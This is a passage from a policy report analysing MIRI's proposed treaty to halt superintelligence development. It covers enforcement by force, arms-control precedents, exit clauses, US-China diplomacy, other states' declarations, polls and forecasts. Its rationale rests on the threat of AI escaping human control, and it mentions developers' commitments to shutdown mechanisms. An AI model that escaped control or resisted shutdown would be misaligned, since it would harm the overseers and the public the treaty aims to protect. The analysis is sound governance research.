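Attacking a data centre could start a war. If the state attacked had nuclear weapons, the result might be a catastrophe of the kind the treaty is supposed to prevent, and the evidence behind the attack could be wrong. Parties would promise not to retaliate against measured action, but that promise would not bind a state outside the treaty. The legal basis is also doubtful, because MIRI relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one.

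MIRI accepts that such actions are escalatory, but argues that states already use force against weapons programmes whether or not a treaty mentions it, and that an explicit rule would be a clearer deterrent and make abuse easier to limit. Any action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacking state would have to publish its aims and its conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The council would then review the state's actions.

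This reply works better for weaker states than for the United States and China. Either country could use its veto on the council to block a finding that it had run a secret project or bombed another country's. The main restraint on each would probably be the fear that the other would resume development too.

Force can also make verification harder. MIRI cites as a precedent the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, which set the programme back but left outsiders less sure of what remained. In November 2025, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Iran had not let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities for the UN, return to the bombed sites. According to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026), the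 strikes destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, but inspectors had still not seen another plant that Iran declared in 2025.

### What arms control suggests

The most developed inspection system supports the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities. Its inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material and check them with site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. Much of this approach suits AI chips because they are expensive physical objects made in a few factories. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports sceptical views of the comparison. It also reports researcher Mauricio Baker's 2023 argument that, with enough preparation, checks on chips could become about as manageable as nuclear checks.

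The comparison is imperfect even for hardware. Border detectors can pick up nuclear material because it is radioactive, but chips give off no such signal. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also stays roughly constant, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given model. The comparison is weakest for software, because people can copy a model or an algorithm at almost no cost. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can confirm, while no equivalent test shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

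The NPT has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built nuclear weapons. The world has lived with these failures, but by MIRI's standard, even one such failure with superintelligence would be a disaster.

MIRI models its challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, the director-general must send a team as soon as possible after a request, and the council can stop the visit only by a three-quarters vote. The inspected state has no right to refuse, yet no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments may fear the political cost of an accusation, or a demand to inspect their own sites in return. MIRI's version would speed up access by requiring a state to open the site within 24 hours, but the United States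 and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block a visit to its own sites. The inspections would therefore be most useful against third countries, even though the main reason for having them is that the two powers distrust each other.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that states have notoriously violated it. Russia's president Boris Yeltsin later admitted to a violation. Governments tried to add a verification protocol in the 1990s, but the American drug industry lobbied against it for fear of losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). States are still discussing the problem, and a working group is due to make recommendations on compliance and verification, among other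 subjects, in 2027, according to *Risky Business* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit.

This may be the most worrying precedent for AI. Under MIRI's agreement, foreign inspectors would see the training code and data of some of the world's most valuable companies, which would have at least as much reason to object as the drug firms did. Unlike biological weapons work, large training runs need specialised equipment that inspectors can count. That makes a cap on computation much easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons, but counting equipment helps little in verifying a ban on research.

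### How the limits would end

MIRI's agreement would have no expiry date. MIRI suggests that governments might lift the limits once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. It also wants strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Governments might add conditions of their own, such as a plan for mass unemployment. These conditions appear in the explanation of the draft, but its articles provide only for a review conference every three years and amendment by consensus of the council. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the limits in place indefinitely.

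Existing treaties offer drafters little guidance on how to end limits on AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, ozone and climate, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly set out how one state can leave or how long the treaty lasts.

Finke compares several possible conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed end date is easy to verify but does not depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race. A period without serious accidents is weak evidence, because the record would cover only the restricted systems, not the more powerful ones that would follow. Direct measures of progress in safety would be the most accurate, but experts do not agree on what they should be. Possible measures include whether a capable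 model withstands paid attackers' attempts to provoke harmful behaviour and whether researchers can fully explain a model's outputs.

Finke therefore recommends that the limits last for five years while a new body works out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would then have to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. The parties would not have to settle the science before signing, but a government that wants the limits to lapse would have a reason to reject every proposal. A safer rule would continue the limits until the parties agreed otherwise, though fewer states might sign a treaty with no guaranteed way out.

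Both plans also let a state withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances, with 12 months' notice under MIRI's plan and four under Finke's. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause only on the assumption that a country outside the treaty might start to catch up, and chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre.

What happens to a departing state's chips matters more than how much notice it gives. A state that kept 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's training limit within three days of leaving. MIRI would therefore require a departing state to hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, and would still allow other states to act against it afterwards. MIRI found no clear precedent for such strict exit terms. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build the defences that the treaty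 prohibited. A great power that left an AI treaty would probably do so to use its chips, so it would have little reason to surrender them first.

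## Whether governments would sign

A treaty on frontier AI would do little without the United States and China, where most such systems are developed. Neither government has endorsed a binding limit on how capable AI may become. Many other governments want stronger international oversight, but they have signed only political declarations, none of which contains such a limit.

### The United States and China

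At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published that week. Two days later, while hosting China's president, Xi Jinping, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Taken literally, that could mean a freeze, but The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted it as continued opposition to guardrails. He opposed global regulation again in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He says he is resisting new guardrails to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

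Xi sounds more receptive. At the White House he said that AI development should always remain under human control, and he repeated the point in Shenzhen. But a government could accept this principle and still allow almost any level of capability, as long as it believed that its laboratories could control what they build. Xi's remarks are better evidence that China would talk about safety than that it would accept a cap.

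China also wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, as its foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to coordinate rules and help more countries benefit from AI. Neither idea includes a limit on training. A UN process would at least let China help write the rules, which it did not do for the Council of Europe's convention.

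At their September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the first a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but China's announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers only to artificial intelligence.

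As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The dialogue might cover more, since US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods could eventually help inspectors agree on what counts as dangerous, but exchanging them would not oblige either country to stop anything.

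It is unclear whether China and the US have held another session of their AI dialogue since the summit. They held the first during trade talks shortly before the summit and planned the next for November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the official Chinese account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a dialogue session.

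Bessent said after Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account records only Xi's general call for human control. Xi and President Joe Biden made a similar agreement in November 2024 to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the 2024 agreement as the most significant result of talks that had otherwise achieved little.

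These agreements were relatively easy because neither country wants a machine to start a war, whereas a cap on training would require both to give up something they want. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. MIRI's agreement would require the United States to replace this policy of staying ahead with limits that applied equally to both countries.

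A cap might suit China better, since it would stop the United States from extending its lead. But Chinese leaders could see it as a way to keep their country permanently in second place, especially if they expect their chip industry to catch up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What other governments have endorsed

Twenty countries and the European Commission backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Finland and Norway led the effort, and the signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The Call asks companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

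The Call comes closest to a treaty in its last request, which is that UN member states "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Such an institution could carry out the inspections that a treaty needs, but the Call does not say that development would stop when AI crosses a threshold. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the Call as seeking binding international oversight, although its text does not use the word "binding" and commits signatories only to exploring the institution.

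The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has fewer government signatories but more detailed commitments. Nine governments signed it on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and no Chinese company did.

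The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publication of the results, and a system for reporting incidents. Developers also commit to building mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, a stage that the Council of Europe's convention largely exempts. These promises do not limit the size of the models a company can train, and the declaration sets no penalty for breaking them.

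Singapore has suggested a legally binding text. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN on 26 September that governments should explore all options, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He also suggested an international institution that would do for AI some of what the IAEA does for nuclear technology and the International Telecommunication Union does for telecoms. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, also called for a common legal framework. Balakrishnan wants "clear limits on what autonomous systems can do" but opposes a halt, so even a successful convention of the kind he suggests might not restrict training.

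The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Because the G20 includes the United States and China, its support would matter more than that of a group of middle powers. The compact is still a negotiating aim, and the plan does not include a cap.

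Twenty-four countries have signed the Call, the Paris Declaration or both. They could not cap American or Chinese laboratories by agreeing among themselves, but they control access to their own markets. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements, and to halt the most dangerous work at home. If enough large economies excluded these companies together, developers would have a financial reason to accept limits. Exclusion would work less well against a government project, or a laboratory that kept its best models for internal use.

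### National bills and public opinion

Some legislators want to ban superintelligence without waiting for a treaty. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Neither country had enacted a ban by early December.

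An American ban would matter even without a treaty, because it would apply to most of the leading developers. It could also make a treaty easier for the United States to join, since the country would already have much of the law it needed. But the ban would not bind China, and legislators who fear losing the race would probably ask why their own country should stop first.

Voters may be more willing than their governments. In January 2025, YouGov polled about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in late September and early October 2025, and 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Both groups campaign for limits of this kind.

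The American result combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI after enough testing. The second group might support the Conditional AI Safety Treaty but oppose an indefinite halt. Neither result measures support for a treaty, since someone can favour a ban at home but object to foreign inspectors or doubt that China would comply. Support could also fall if pollsters mentioned drawbacks such as slower medical research, lost investment or the possible use of force.

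General worry about AI is weak evidence that governments would sign a treaty, because a worried voter might instead want stricter national regulation or a faster American programme to stay ahead of China. Public concern about catastrophic risk had been growing before the September summit, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

### Why states might refuse

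MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its proposed agreement does not yet exist. The most obvious obstacle is that each government might gain by breaking a treaty while the other kept it. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. Balakrishnan thinks China has reason not to hold back, since it missed the industrial revolution, suffered more than a century of humiliation, and does not intend to miss the next such revolution.

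Supporters of a treaty answer that a country which lost control of a superintelligence would destroy itself along with its rivals. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher uses this argument to deny that secretly building one would be a gain. A simple calculation shows when the argument works. Suppose a government would gain G from a successful secret project and lose L if it lost control of the system, which it thinks would happen with probability p. Ignoring the risk of getting caught, cheating pays on average when

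(1 − p)G > pL, or p < G / (G + L).

If losing control of AI would be nine times as bad as success would be good, cheating is worth the risk whenever the chance of losing control is below 10%. A government that agreed with MIRI about the danger would have little reason to cheat, and might limit its AI development even without a treaty. One that put the chance at 1% would be tempted to cheat, and only a good chance of detection and a heavy penalty would deter it. The treaty therefore depends partly on persuading governments that the danger is real, and the less they believe it, the better verification has to be.

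Even a government confident that it could control its own AI might prefer a treaty to a race. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that countries could sabotage each other's projects for fear of being dominated by whoever finished first, and that this sabotage could escalate into war. The argument does not depend on AI escaping human control, so it may appeal more to officials who doubt MIRI's main premise. But it works only if each side believes the other could discover and disrupt its project.

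Another objection is that it is too late for a halt. Balakrishnan attributes this to superpower rivalry and the huge financial incentives of companies that already have frontier models. These obstacles are political, but MIRI says its agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, although further AI progress could make it less effective. Existing models would remain, but a cap could still prevent much more powerful ones. A serious accident could change the incentives Balakrishnan describes, though waiting for one would be risky.

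States would also give up benefits by signing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) concedes that AI capabilities are valuable and that governments do not want to fall behind their rivals. The exceptions it proposes for existing models and specialised work would preserve some of these benefits, but not those that only a more capable general system could provide.

The loss might seem especially unfair to countries that have gained little from AI so far. The Call for Control says that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI, and Balakrishnan wants any lasting agreement to give every state a meaningful stake. A treaty that shared access to safe models would meet this concern better than one that only prohibited training. But sharing would be harder to win support for in Washington, where officials see the American lead as a source of security.

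Finally, monitoring could strengthen authoritarian rule. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose warns of permanent tyranny under a world government, but the danger could also arise inside a single country. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* cites a 2025 report that calls China's enforcement of its AI rules "selective and uneven" and driven by campaigns. Officials who enforced a treaty this way could use its powers against disfavoured companies or researchers while ignoring a state project. According to the post, full regulatory independence is unrealistic in China, and competence, transparency and oversight are more promising.

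This danger depends on what inspectors monitor. Counting chips in large data centres reveals little about private citizens. Checking compliance with a research ban means questioning scientists, tracking their jobs and screening their code, which would give a repressive government much more to abuse. Negotiators could reduce the risk by limiting the treaty to hardware, but better algorithms would then weaken the cap sooner.

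### Forecasts

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, have answered several versions of this question. The latest available probabilities date from early June 2026, before the September summit and that autumn's declarations, so they are not current. The 2025 figures are useful mainly for comparing how people answer different questions.

| Event | Deadline | Forecasters | Probability | Date of figure |
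|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI | Before 2030 | 110 | 5% | 5 June 2026 |
| US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development | Before 2029 | 144 | 9% | 4 June 2026 |
| US and China sign a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" | Before 2030 | 26 | 26% | August 2025 |
| US and China are party to such a treaty | 2030 | 22 | 16% | August 2025 |
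| US signs a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons | Before 2031 | 48 | 5% | October 2025 |

Forecasts gave a higher probability to the agreement to limit frontier AI than to the AGI treaty, even though the agreement's deadline was a year earlier. One likely reason is that "agreement" could include a non-binding political deal. The 9% from Metaculus is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of a binding treaty.

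The third and fourth questions are worded even more loosely, because a treaty that monitors AI development without limiting it could count. Someone might count the Council of Europe's convention, which the United States has already signed, because its parties must assess the risks of AI systems. If it took effect, the United States ratified it and China joined, both countries would be party to an AI treaty that did not limit frontier training. This is unlikely, but it shows why a high probability on such a question would be weak evidence that governments would agree to a cap.

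Signing a treaty is also different from becoming party to it. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. If both did the same with an AI treaty, it would count as a yes on a question about signing but not on one about membership. In the August 2025 figures from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, the probability of joint membership was about three-fifths that of joint signature. Few people answered the two questions, and they may not have been the same people, so the exact ratio means little.

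In the United States, a president who wanted to ratify an AI treaty would normally need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. China would also have to join the same treaty. Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) covers a narrower ban, on autonomous weapons, and requires only an American signature, but forecasters gave it a 5% chance.
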